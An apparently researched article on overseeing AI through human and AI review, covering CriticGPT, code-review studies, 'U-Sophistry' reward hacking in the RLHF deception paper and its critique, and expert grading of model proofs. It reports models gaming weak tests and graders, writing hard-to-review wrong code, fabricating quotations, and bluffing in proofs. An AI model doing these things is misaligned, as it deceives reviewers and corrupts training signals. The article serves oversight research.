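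### One real bug and two quibbles

One sample critique deals with a bug that ChatGPT made without anyone's help. The task was to write a function that opens a file only if it lies inside the directory /safedir. In simplified form, ChatGPT's check was:

```
if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
    raise FileAccessError
```

The check correctly accepts /safedir/notes.txt and rejects /home/notes.txt, but it also accepts /safedir_private/keys.txt, because that path begins with "/safedir" too. CriticGPT's comment identified this fault and also warned about symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another location and could lead out of the directory. The comment suggested a Python function that compares paths one directory at a time. That would fix the problem with similar names but not the one with links, because the function compares the text of the paths without following links.

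The same critique lists as problems that the program opens files only for reading and that it prints its error messages. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critique overstates these issues. In another sample, on an encryption program, at least one comment describes a bug that doesn't exist. To use such a critique, a reviewer has to separate the security hole from the quibbles, which takes some of the same expertise as finding the hole.

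### What people and critics caught

On code with inserted bugs, CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT prompted to act as a critic both caught substantially more bugs than the human reviewers did. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. Training also greatly improved the critic. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT did, even without the search.

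McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons why people did poorly, in order of importance. People wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments, despite having fifty minutes. They sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library. And some bugs were hard to spot. The first reason suggests that part of the gap came from how much people wrote down, which better instructions or pay might change. The researchers also say that some people could surely outperform the models, but that this group was representative of the reviewers OpenAI was using.

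The second test used natural bugs, taken from ChatGPT answers that a reviewer had already marked down for a clear problem. These bugs were less severe than the inserted ones and easier to catch. The set couldn't include bugs that reviewers always overlook, so the test probably overstates how well human reviewers find bugs. Raters still preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons.

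Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT started from its critique and could edit it. They often kept or deleted its comments, but less often added their own. Their critiques were considerably more comprehensive than those of people working alone, and raters preferred them in 60.4% of comparisons. Within the paper's margins of error, that is no different from the result for CriticGPT by itself. OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), says that people with help outperformed those without it 60% of the time. The figure is how often a second reviewer preferred the assisted critique, so it doesn't show that people with help found 60% more bugs or were right 60% more often.

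### Missed bugs and invented ones

Human reviewers rarely invented problems. CriticGPT did so much more often, and plain ChatGPT more often still. Reviewers working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, and they invented fewer problems than it did, though more than reviewers working without it.

A critic can almost always catch more bugs by making more claims, but a longer list is also more likely to include something false. McAleese and colleagues compare this to the trade-off between recall, the share of real bugs that a critic finds, and precision, the share of its claims that are true. Changing the search bonus moves CriticGPT along this trade-off, and the teams did better than CriticGPT did at any setting.

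Both kinds of error can make the training signal worse. If a critic misses a bug, the reviewer may approve faulty code. If it invents one and the reviewer believes it, correct code gets a low rating and the model learns to avoid it. The researchers didn't know which balance between missed and invented bugs would produce the best training data. Testing this would have required collecting separate human verdicts and training a separate model for each balance, which was too expensive.

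### A second look at "flawless" answers

OpenAI also ran a version of the critic without the search on a large share of the ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". Most of these answers weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer looked at the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When second reviewers looked at "flawless" answers without a critique, they marked down only 6% of them by a similar amount.

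The two percentages cover different sets of answers. The 24% covers only those in which the critic reported a problem, while the 6% appears to cover "flawless" answers in general. If the critic had reported a problem in a quarter of the answers, for example, 24% of that quarter would be 6% of all the answers, the same rate as for a second look without help. The second reviewers also knew what the critic had claimed, and some may have believed an invented fault. The experiment is better evidence that a critic can help people decide where to look. When the researchers prioritized the critiques with the highest reward scores, reviewers found real problems more often and saw fewer invented ones.

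Even without a critic, a second person found a serious problem in 6% of the answers that the first had called flawless.

### Where the critic gave no significant help

In an experiment described in an appendix, OpenAI checked reviewers' verdicts against test results. The researchers took hard, competition-style programming problems and had ChatGPT attempt each one repeatedly until it produced one solution that passed all the tests and one that failed. Reviewers had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution from each pair without running any code. They got worse as the problems got harder, and seeing a critique of each solution made no significant difference.

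McAleese and colleagues suspect that the test put the critic at a disadvantage. The solutions came from many attempts, while the critic had only one attempt at finding the bug. The critic was also an early version without the search, and reviewers had less than half their usual time and couldn't run the code. The result therefore doesn't prove that critics are useless on hard problems. But while reviewers in the other experiments rated critiques, this one tested whether a critique leads a person to the right verdict, which is what RLHF requires.

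Inserted bugs also differ from the mistakes models make on their own. Reinforcement learning taught the critic to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, and without the search it could be less comprehensive than plain ChatGPT on natural bugs. The programs were also short, each in a single file, and the researchers didn't investigate bugs spread over many lines. They also say that CriticGPT still invented problems at quite a high rate.

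### Does catching more bugs produce a better model?

OpenAI wanted better reviews so it could train better models, and McAleese and colleagues say they assumed that better reviews would have this effect. A direct test would train one model on verdicts from reviewers with a critic and another on verdicts from reviewers without one, then compare the code the two models write. The researchers considered this test too expensive.

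The CriticGPT paper also gives a reason the assumption might fail. Reviewers who all read the same critic's comments may come to share its mistakes, and consistent mistakes do more harm in training than scattered ones.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) provides some evidence that this can happen. In its experiment, 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions, and some of them saw suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but did make them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. A model scored much higher when the researchers tested it against labels made with such suggestions. Code leaves less room for opinion, and a reviewer can run it to check a claim, so the effect may be weaker in code review.

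Later research has come closer to the missing step, though it used AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) evaluates debate, in which models argue over an answer before a weaker judge, as a source of training labels. It also cites a study of four oversight games in which every method became less successful as the supervised model grew stronger.

### OpenAI's later code reviewer

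In June 2024 OpenAI said it was beginning to integrate models like CriticGPT into its RLHF labelling. Eighteen months later, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) described a different system in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was built for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. The new reviewer is part of Codex, OpenAI's coding model. With the ability to search the whole codebase and run code, it catches more critical bugs and raises fewer false alarms than a model that sees only the proposed change.

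This system balances missed and invented bugs differently. Developers stop reading a tool that wastes their time, so Trębacz and colleagues accept that it will miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms. A comment is worth making if the time it is expected to save exceeds the time needed to check it plus the expected time lost to a false alarm. Suppose a real bug would take up 60 minutes later, checking the comment takes 15, and a false alarm wastes a further 10. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves 30 − 15 − 5 = 10 minutes on average. A comment with a 30% chance loses 4 minutes (18 − 15 − 7 = −4).

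For training, OpenAI makes the opposite choice and uses automated checks meant to catch as many of its coding models' mistakes as possible, accepting that they are over-sensitive. These checks can also use information about the task that a reviewer of real-world code wouldn't have. Trębacz and colleagues keep the two systems separate because a model that learns to satisfy a single checker could become overly cautious or develop a stilted style. This partly answers the question the CriticGPT researchers left open, although the post doesn't report an experiment comparing different balances between catching mistakes and avoiding false alarms.

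By October 2025 the deployed reviewer was reviewing more than 100,000 outside code changes a day. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The figure was 46% for changes written entirely by Codex. These rates are only a rough guide to accuracy, since an author can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. They also vary a lot with the setting. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analyzed review conversations from 300 open-source projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions, a significantly lower rate than for human reviewers' suggestions.

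Even OpenAI has difficulty getting a true error rate. In a talk with the same title as the post, Trębacz (2025) said that the company had hired very experienced engineers to judge the comments, who still found it very hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct. Trębacz had the same trouble with comments on her own code. More than once she thought a comment was wrong, then found after an hour of investigating that Codex was right. She also pointed out that the same model writes and reviews the code, which raises the risk that it will learn to write flawed code that its own reviews don't catch. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer has so far remained about as effective on Codex's code as on people's, but they have no clean way to measure this.

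Independent tests show that the trade-off persists in late 2026. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on code changes with known defects, found that the best systems catch about a third of them. One product, Gemini Code Assist, made useful comments 78.0% of the time but caught only 8.1% of the known defects, so its comments alone would give a developer a very misleading impression of it.

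### Later tests of people with AI help

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran an experiment similar to OpenAI's, but with professional developers. They planted 48 issues in 12 short programs. Most were maintainability problems, and the rest were functional faults, such as a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 and so turned 255 into 377 instead of FF. The 29 developers reviewed some programs from scratch and others starting from a ChatGPT review.

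Developers found a median of 50% of the planted issues with or without ChatGPT's review. Its reviews already contained 42% of the issues on average, so developers who started from one added very little. They concentrated on the lines that ChatGPT had commented on, while those working from scratch together covered more of the code. Developers who started from ChatGPT's review commented on more minor issues but didn't save time. In a third condition, the researchers secretly wrote a review that listed every planted issue and presented it as automatic. Developers then typically reported all of them. People with a critic seem to do about as well as the critic, in general. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automatic review only after reviewers have submitted their own comments, whereas OpenAI's reviewers started with CriticGPT's critique already filled in.

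The ChatGPT in that experiment ran on GPT-4, which is now far out of date. But *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites a controlled study with these findings as a reason not to trust AI reviews too much, and more recent experiments also find that people follow the AI. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), 34 participants decided whether to accept or reject real code changes, each shown with an AI recommendation. They followed the recommendation 89% of the time when it came with review comments. When the AI also explained its comments next to the relevant lines, participants trusted it more but followed it less often, perhaps because the explanations gave them something to question.

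*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest error rate. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's output, and some researchers hope that people can review AI-written assertions instead of whole programs. In the experiment, 86 programmers saw a function they could assume was correct and an AI-written assertion about it. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. If there were equal numbers of each, about 41% of the assertions they accepted would be incorrect.

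The hardest example involved a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion looks reasonable but counts duplicates in the first list. If that list contains two 1s and the second contains one, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion requires two. Only 10% of the programmers who saw the assertion recognized that it was wrong.

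Most of the assertions came with an AI-written explanation, but the explanations didn't help overall. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, programmers were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with none. Experience made no measurable difference. Programmers took an average of 123 seconds when they correctly rejected a bad assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one, but they were about equally confident in both cases.

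Many companies now leave part of this review to the AI. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, which a company that sells AI code review sponsored. Forty-seven percent of respondents said their organization relies on coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

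People who do feel confident may still be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a bug. Participants readily noticed the bug if it made a check fail, but when all the checks passed, they often missed it and remained highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the bug, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

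## Ten-minute reviews of code from a model trained to pass them

If reviewers keep missing the same kind of fault, a model trained on their verdicts may learn to produce more of it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried to measure this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, published at ICLR 2025). For programming problems and questions about long stories, they had people judge a model's output from before and after training, then compared the verdicts with gold labels. Other researchers later found serious flaws in the story experiment and smaller ones in the programming experiment.

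### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards that the same output can earn:

- The true reward depends on whether the output is correct.
- The human reward depends on whether a reviewer with limited time judges it correct.
- The training reward is an automatic score that stands in for the reviewer during training.

The faulty function from earlier, which looks for the largest number in a list but starts from 0, has a true reward of 0 because it fails on [-3, -1]. A reviewer who tries only [2, 7, 5] and [-4, 6] will approve it, so its human reward is 1. A reward model that learned from such reviewers would probably score it highly too.

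Reward hacking only requires a gap between the training reward and the true reward, and people can often spot the result easily. In one older experiment, a model raised its automatic score by writing barely readable summaries. Wen and colleagues looked for a worse case, in which a model raises its training reward in ways that also fool people. They thought this was likely because the reviewers' weaknesses carry over into the training reward. They call the effect "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended") to distinguish it from deception that researchers deliberately train or instruct a model to produce.

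### Random and consistent mistakes

Suppose reviewers approve a share t of correct programs and a share f of wrong ones, and their mistakes are random. Correct programs then receive an average reward of t and wrong ones receive f, a difference of t − f. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.3, the difference is 0.5, half of what a perfect reviewer would produce. Training will need more examples, but the model still gets the highest average reward by writing correct programs.

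Training does not correct faults that a reviewer consistently misses. A reviewer who never tries a list of negative numbers will always approve a function that fails on such lists, so the function gets the same reward as a correct one. If programs with this kind of fault are easier to write than correct ones, training will make them more common. The reviewer's false positive rate may be low at first, because few of the model's programs have the fault, and then rise as the model writes more of them.

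In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of mistake on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained small models with an automatic grader that had the right answers, and made the grader err in controlled ways. When it flipped verdicts at random, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate as with a perfect grader. The outcome was similar when it rejected correct answers written in a particular format, because the models learned to avoid that format.

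Consistently accepting the same kinds of wrong answers did more damage. When the grader accepted answers that were nearly right, the models soon got full reward for almost everything, and their accuracy stalled. When it accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the models learned to begin with that word. They mostly kept doing the arithmetic, but their accuracy also stalled. When the word it accepted was "python", the models learned to write code and make up its output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

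The false positive rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. Accuracy could collapse even if the grader initially accepted very few wrong answers. Testing reviewers on an untrained model's output is therefore a poor guide to how they will do later. Egashira and colleagues point out that the false positive rate stays constant during training if the grader's errors are random. If it rises, the model has probably found something that the grader consistently misses.

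Artificial triggers like "python" resemble real weaknesses in language models used as graders. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grading errors, reports that single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the average false positive rate of one such grader, Llama-3-70B, to 80.6%.

Training doesn't always amplify a consistent grading mistake, however. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares training on a standard set of weak programming tests, which accept the same wrong programs every time, with training on a stricter version. After 400 training steps, the model trained on the stricter tests was only 0.20 percentage points ahead, and the model trained on the weak tests was earning no more of its reward from wrong programs than at the start. Training can spread a fault only if the model can easily find and repeat it. Experiments with people are needed to determine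 whether human reviewers have blind spots like that.

### Training on the two easiest tests

For the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small open model. They first trained it to imitate correct solutions from APPS, a collection of algorithmic programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. Then they applied reinforcement learning on 2,165 problems. A program's true reward was 1 if it passed all the tests for its problem and 0 otherwise.

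The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they used no human reviews in this training and wrote a rule to imitate reviewers. In a pilot study, people mostly checked programs by writing simple tests, about 2.4 per program, and avoided complicated inputs such as large numbers or long strings. So the rule gave a program a training reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem. The researchers measured a test's simplicity by how many of the model's programs passed it before reinforcement learning. For example, if 60 of 100 sampled programs pass test A, 52 pass test B and 9 pass test C, the rule checks only A and B, and a program that passes both gets the full reward even if it fails C.

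Wen and colleagues defend this substitute by comparing it with the verdicts that reviewers later gave. The rule's correlation with a human verdict was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between two reviewers. True correctness had a lower correlation with the human verdicts, 0.49.

These figures are respectable, but a single correlation over all programs can't show whether the rule and the reviewers approve the same wrong programs, which is what matters here. Both approve many correct programs, and that alone produces some correlation.

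### The reviews

The researchers hired 20 people and gave each a training round of ten programs. They dropped those whose work looked like ChatGPT's or who were very careless, for example by writing tests in the wrong input format. The ten who remained were mainly computer science or electronic engineering students. All had experience with Python, and some had entered programming contests.

The reviewers checked two programs for each of 250 problems, one from the model before reinforcement learning and one from the model after it. They didn't know which model had written a program, and nobody saw the same problem twice. They had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct. Unlike the reviewers who judged competition code for OpenAI in the CriticGPT project, they could run the program and write their own tests. The interface blocked copying to keep them from pasting the code into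 ChatGPT.

Reviewers gave their confidence that the program was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence and $4 for one at partial confidence. A wrong verdict earned them $1 at full confidence and $2 at partial confidence, and "unsure" also earned $2. Even a reviewer who was guessing would therefore earn the most by claiming to be certain, with an average of $5, compared with $3 at partial confidence and $2 for "unsure". This makes the confidence ratings hard to interpret, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. But the payments still encouraged reviewers to choose the verdict they thought more likely, and the main results depend only on that.

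### More approvals, mostly of wrong programs

After training, reviewers approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's programs, but the share of correct programs barely increased. Reviewers gave the wrong verdict 31.3% of the time before training and 45.7% after it. Their false positive rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

Approvals and reviewers' errors rose by almost exactly the same amount. If the share of correct programs stayed about the same, practically all of the additional approvals must have gone to wrong programs, because approving more correct ones would have lowered errors.

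Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. This keeps the comparison fair, because the reviewers faced the same problems each time, but it also makes the sample smaller. The two versions were both right or both wrong on 200 of the 250 problems, in roughly equal numbers, so the false positive rates are based on about 100 problems.

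Nine of the ten reviewers made more errors on the trained model's programs. The p-value for the change in their error rates was 0.049, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. With so few reviewers, the size of the effect is quite uncertain, though its direction is fairly consistent. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the extra errors. Reviewers spent an average of 558 seconds on a program from the trained model, compared with 540 seconds before training, and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

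Another experiment suggests that the two-test reward was responsible. Wen and colleagues trained a version of the model with the true reward, which required a program to pass every APPS test, and had people review its output on 160 of the problems. This model did write more correct programs. The false positive rate rose much less than with the two-test reward, and reviewers' confidence was a better guide to whether they were right.

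### How wrong programs got through

Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote. After training, they could pass all of a reviewer's three to five tests, although the model had never encountered those tests. On a problem about counting words inside and outside parentheses, one program passed four tests and left the reviewer certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests.

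The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that reviewers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one problem, a magician puts a bone at position 1 on a table and swaps cups to move it around. There are holes at some positions, and the bone falls in as soon as it is over one. The program has to print the bone's final position. Before training, the model wrote a program that could write past the end of a list, and reviewers easily spotted this. After training, its solution was, in simplified form:

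```
position = 1
for a, b in swaps:
    if position == a:
        position = b
    elif position == b:
        position = a
    if position in holes:
        break
print(position)
```

The code looks tidy, won't crash, and passed both of the reviewer's tests, but it checks for a hole only after a swap. If there is a hole at position 1, where the bone starts, the bone should fall in at once and stay there. Instead, if the first swap is between positions 1 and 2, the program moves the bone to 2. To catch this, a reviewer has to think of testing a hole at the starting position. It is a missing case, like the lists with only negative numbers, and passing two tests gives a reviewer little reason to look for it.

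Other programs were hard to read. The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions, small named pieces of code that a reader can check separately. They also had higher cyclomatic complexity, which increases with the number of branches and loops. One problem asks whether two parallel lines can pass through a set of points. The earlier model wrote a simple chain of conditions, and reviewers saw without running the code that one was missing. The trained model wrote tangled loops and conditions. Its reviewer gave up on following the logic and wrote three tests, all of which the program passed. That program passed 32.6% of the APPS tests, while the more readable program that reviewers rejected passed 58.1%.

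Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs without human reviewers, using a classifier that reads the model's internal activations. This method had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained to pass the reviews.

### What an approval is worth

When a developer filters training data by reviewers' verdicts, what matters is how many of the approved programs are correct. If a share c of all the programs is correct, reviewers approve ct correct programs and (1 − c)f wrong ones for every program they see. The share of approved programs that are correct is therefore:

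ct / (ct + (1 − c)f)

As an illustration, let c = 0.35, which is close to the model's accuracy before reinforcement learning, and assume t = 0.8. The false positive rates are rounded values from the experiment.

| | f = 0.30 | f = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs approved, per 1,000 reviewed | 280 | 280 |
| Wrong programs approved, per 1,000 reviewed | 195 | 312 |
| Share of approved programs that are correct | 59% | 47% |

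In this example, the approved programs go from mostly correct to mostly wrong, even though the model is no less accurate and the reviewers approve just as many correct programs as before. The approval rate rises from 47.5% to 59.2%, so a developer who saw only that rate would think the model had improved. The model's accuracy would have to rise from 35% to about 46% for approvals to stay as reliable as they were.

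### The story experiment and its flaws

The programming experiment used no human verdicts in training, but the story experiment did. A model read a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Wen and colleagues trained it with two reward models. One had learned from human verdicts on arguments about similar passages, and the other from votes on ChatbotArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

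Thirty-five reviewers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long and would take perhaps 15 minutes to read. Training with the reward model built for the task raised their error rate from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance, and their false positive rate from 41.0% to 65.1%. Training with the ChatbotArena reward model raised the error rate from 40.8% to 48.2% and the false positive rate from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained model became better at inventing evidence. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the reviewer cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

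Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a simpler explanation for much of this when they reran the experiment with the published code. The code cut each story down to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model. GPT-4o compared the short and full versions and judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The models they trained each gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers.

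The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so they couldn't check the argument against the text. The model being trained usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognized it, so there was almost nothing to reward except how convincing the argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues then ran a corrected version with the ChatbotArena reward model. They gave both models the whole story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

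Chandna and colleagues also ran a version that kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories short again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy barely rose above chance, so most of the improvement came from having the full story. But this version no longer showed training reward rising while accuracy fell, which is how they define reward hacking here. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original reward hacking, although their summary says it does. The new model or the new prompts must also have mattered, but the researchers didn't test these separately.

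Chandna and colleagues have milder criticisms of the programming experiment. The experiment's code cut off about 30% of problem descriptions after 384 tokens, so the model sometimes had to solve a problem without reading all of it. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the model to write dense code that was harder to review. Chandna and colleagues measured the initial model's accuracy at 35%, similar to the original figure. They didn't repeat the reinforcement learning on programs or any of the human reviews. They say they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect on programs.

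### The reply, and what survives

The version of the critique on the forum LessWrong includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, meant to simulate supervision by people who don't have time to check everything, such as reviewers who can't read a long article or write many tests. They never instructed the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving. They also argue that many training programs cut off long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may have to do the same.

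The reply makes a fair point that developers often use exploitable rewards without wanting the model to deceive anyone. But the original paper describes its training as standard practice and doesn't mention the shortened stories or that the reward models couldn't see them. A busy reviewer who skims an article is also in a better position than a reward model that never receives it. The story experiment shows that a model can learn to persuade when it has no way to work out the right answer, which is much less than the original paper claims. It is weak evidence of what RLHF does when the model and the reward model have the information they need.

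The programming result is more reliable. The two easiest tests are a weak check, but they do measure something about the program, and a model that saw the whole problem could earn the reward by solving it. The critics found no fault in the reviews. Reviewers approved more wrong programs after the model was trained, and the version trained on all the tests had a much smaller effect on their decisions.

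The explanation for the result is less certain, especially for the loss of readability. The rule only ran tests, so messy code didn't count against the model. Real reviewers might have marked it down, and training with a reward model based on their verdicts might then have led to clearer code. The length limit may also have made the code denser. The loss of readability could therefore come from this setup and not from training on human verdicts in general.

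The model never trained on human verdicts, so the title's reference to RLHF doesn't really fit the programming half. More exactly, a model trained on a few easy tests learned to write programs that also passed the easy tests people thought of. This may make the result more relevant in 2026, when developers train coding models largely on tests and people review the code afterwards. If the tests and the reviewers overlook the same cases, a reviewer's approval adds little to a passed test. But the evidence comes from one small, now very outdated model and from ten students working outside the kind of software project they might know well.

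### Later studies with people

A more recent human study, *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), looked at models that describe images rather than write code. Some of these models' false statements are obvious, like calling a cloudy sky "cloudless". Others are elusive, like calling a boat "wooden" when the picture doesn't clearly show what it is made of. To tell the two apart, the study gave five people 20 seconds to check each statement and recorded how many got it right and how long they took.

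Ordinary reinforcement learning for accuracy improved LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B from 53.4% to 80.6% correct on obvious questions and from 32.7% to 56.8% on elusive ones. That removed more than half of the errors on obvious questions but only about a third of those on elusive ones, so a larger share of the remaining errors were hard to spot. Pang and colleagues report that people found the remaining errors harder to detect.

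The reward in this experiment came from reference answers, so the model had no reviewer to fool. Errors can become harder to detect simply because training removes the obvious ones first. Something similar may have happened with the programs, since a model that learns to pass simple tests stops making the mistakes those tests catch. The remaining faults would then look deceptive, and be just as hard for a reviewer to find, even though the model had learned nothing about reviewers.

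Pang and colleagues used their human verdicts to counteract this by penalizing wrong answers more heavily on questions that people find hard to check. An error gets a weight of 0.8 if only one person in five judged the statement correctly, and 0 if all five did. Across three models, this raised accuracy on elusive questions by 5.8 to 9.7 percentage points compared with ordinary training. In a blind test, ten participants looked at 100 false statements from each version of LLaVA-OneVision. They detected 70% of the original model's errors. They detected a larger share of the errors from the model trained with the new penalty, and spent less time on them.

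*RLHS* (2025) delays the verdict instead. In its human study, people decided whether to buy a product after talking to a chatbot, then rated their satisfaction. Buyers then learned whether the product met their needs, and everyone gave a second rating. The training method simulates this hindsight and rewards a model for how its advice turns out. Models trained this way did better than models trained on immediate feedback in tests outside the area they had trained on. A comparable method for code would delay the verdict until the program had run on real inputs, including ones the reviewer hadn't thought of.

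## Expert verdicts on whole proofs and the automatic graders trained on them

Reviewers can't run a proof written in ordinary mathematical language as they can a program, and often it has no final answer to compare with a key. One false step can invalidate everything after it. Unless someone rewrites the proof in a formal language such as Lean, which a program can check, the only way to judge it is to read it.

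In 2025, researchers had people with olympiad experience judge thousands of model-written proofs, then trained an automatic grader on their verdicts. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used scores from a grader of this kind as the reward for a model that writes proofs.

### Thirteen reviewers and 5,062 proofs

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large public collection of expert verdicts on AI-written proofs. The 13 reviewers had all competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. In four weeks, they graded 5,062 proofs that six language models had written for 1,010 competition problems. About 84% of the problems were at high-school level and the rest at undergraduate level. The organizers kept adjusting the mix of problems so that the models would solve about half of them. The reviewers accepted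 43% of the proofs.

A reviewer marked each proof correct or incorrect, gave a short reason, and could attach comments to particular sentences. The reviewer could see an official solution if one existed. Reviewers could decline a proof that was too convoluted or outside their expertise. They could also flag a verdict as uncertain, which they did for less than 3% of proofs.

Reviewers marked a proof correct if it would earn at least 5 of the 7 points in an olympiad, so a correct proof could contain a small slip or miss a special case that is easy to handle. For example, a solver who divides x² = 3x by x and forgets x = 0 might pass, since the missing case takes one line. Reviewers had to reject a proof that called a difficult step trivial, left out heavy algebra, generalized from a pattern without proving it, or cited a theorem that is hard to find online. The models were instructed not to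 skip steps, and reviewers were to assume that a model couldn't do any step it skipped.

Some of the faults look like routine algebra. In one proof, DeepSeek's R1 correctly showed that a certain sum is at least 3 − S/3 and that S is at least 3. It then concluded that the sum is at least 3 − 3/3 = 2. But 3 − S/3 gets smaller as S grows, so if S is 6, the argument only shows that the sum is at least 1.

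In other proofs, the models bluffed. Grok 3 Mini tested a claim about all acute triangles on a few examples, attributed the numerical discrepancies to rounding, and declared the claim proved. In more than 15 solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same geometry problem from the 2004 IMO shortlist when it seemed to be stuck, often on problems that had nothing to do with geometry. The instructions encouraged the models to admit uncertainty, but they admitted that they couldn't solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and o3 wrote 109 of those.

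After the reviewers had checked several hundred proofs, OpenAI's o4-mini began helping them by summarizing each proof and listing up to four possible problems. It was told to flag anything doubtful and let the reviewer decide, much as CriticGPT's comments helped OpenAI's code reviewers. The proof reviewers said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors.

To test whether the summaries biased the reviewers, Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini judge proofs and measured how often it agreed with the reviewers before and after the change. They found no significant difference and concluded that the summaries introduced no bias. The test is too weak to support that conclusion, because the problems were changing over the same period and overall agreement could stay level even if reviewers paid less attention to lines that o4-mini hadn't flagged. Tufano and colleagues saw developers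 pay less attention to unflagged lines when they had ChatGPT's code reviews. Dekoninck and colleagues did leave the summaries out of the experiments in which o4-mini chose between proofs.

### Estimating the reviewers' error rate

About 10% of the proofs went to two reviewers, who agreed on 90.4% of them. Dekoninck and colleagues use this figure to estimate how often one reviewer is wrong. They assume that every reviewer errs with the same probability p and that the errors are independent. Two reviewers then agree if both are right, which has probability (1 − p)², or if both are wrong, which has probability p²:

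0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

Multiplying out gives 2p(1 − p) = 0.096, so p(1 − p) = 0.048 and p is about 5%. The other solution, 95%, would mean the reviewers were nearly always wrong. Given the margin of error on the 90.4%, p could be anywhere from about 3.6% to 6.5%.

The assumption that the two reviewers err independently is doubtful. The project's coordinator examined the disagreements and found that most arose because one reviewer had missed an error. Reviewers are unlikely to miss errors at random, since some errors are much harder to see than others, and both reviewers will often miss the hardest ones. They then agree, and the formula counts their shared mistake as evidence of accuracy.

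The table below shows how much this could matter for a hypothetical set of 1,000 proofs, of which 570 are faulty, about the share that the reviewers rejected. In this example, reviewers never reject a sound proof, so all 96 disagreements come from faulty ones. In the middle column, reviewers miss faults independently. In the right-hand column, 50 of the faulty proofs contain an error that every reviewer overlooks.

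| | Independent misses | 50 proofs fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two reviewers | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Faulty proofs that one reviewer approves | 53 | 104 |
| False positive rate | 9% | 18% |
| Errors as a share of all verdicts | 5% | 10% |
| Faulty proofs among those approved | 11% | 19% |

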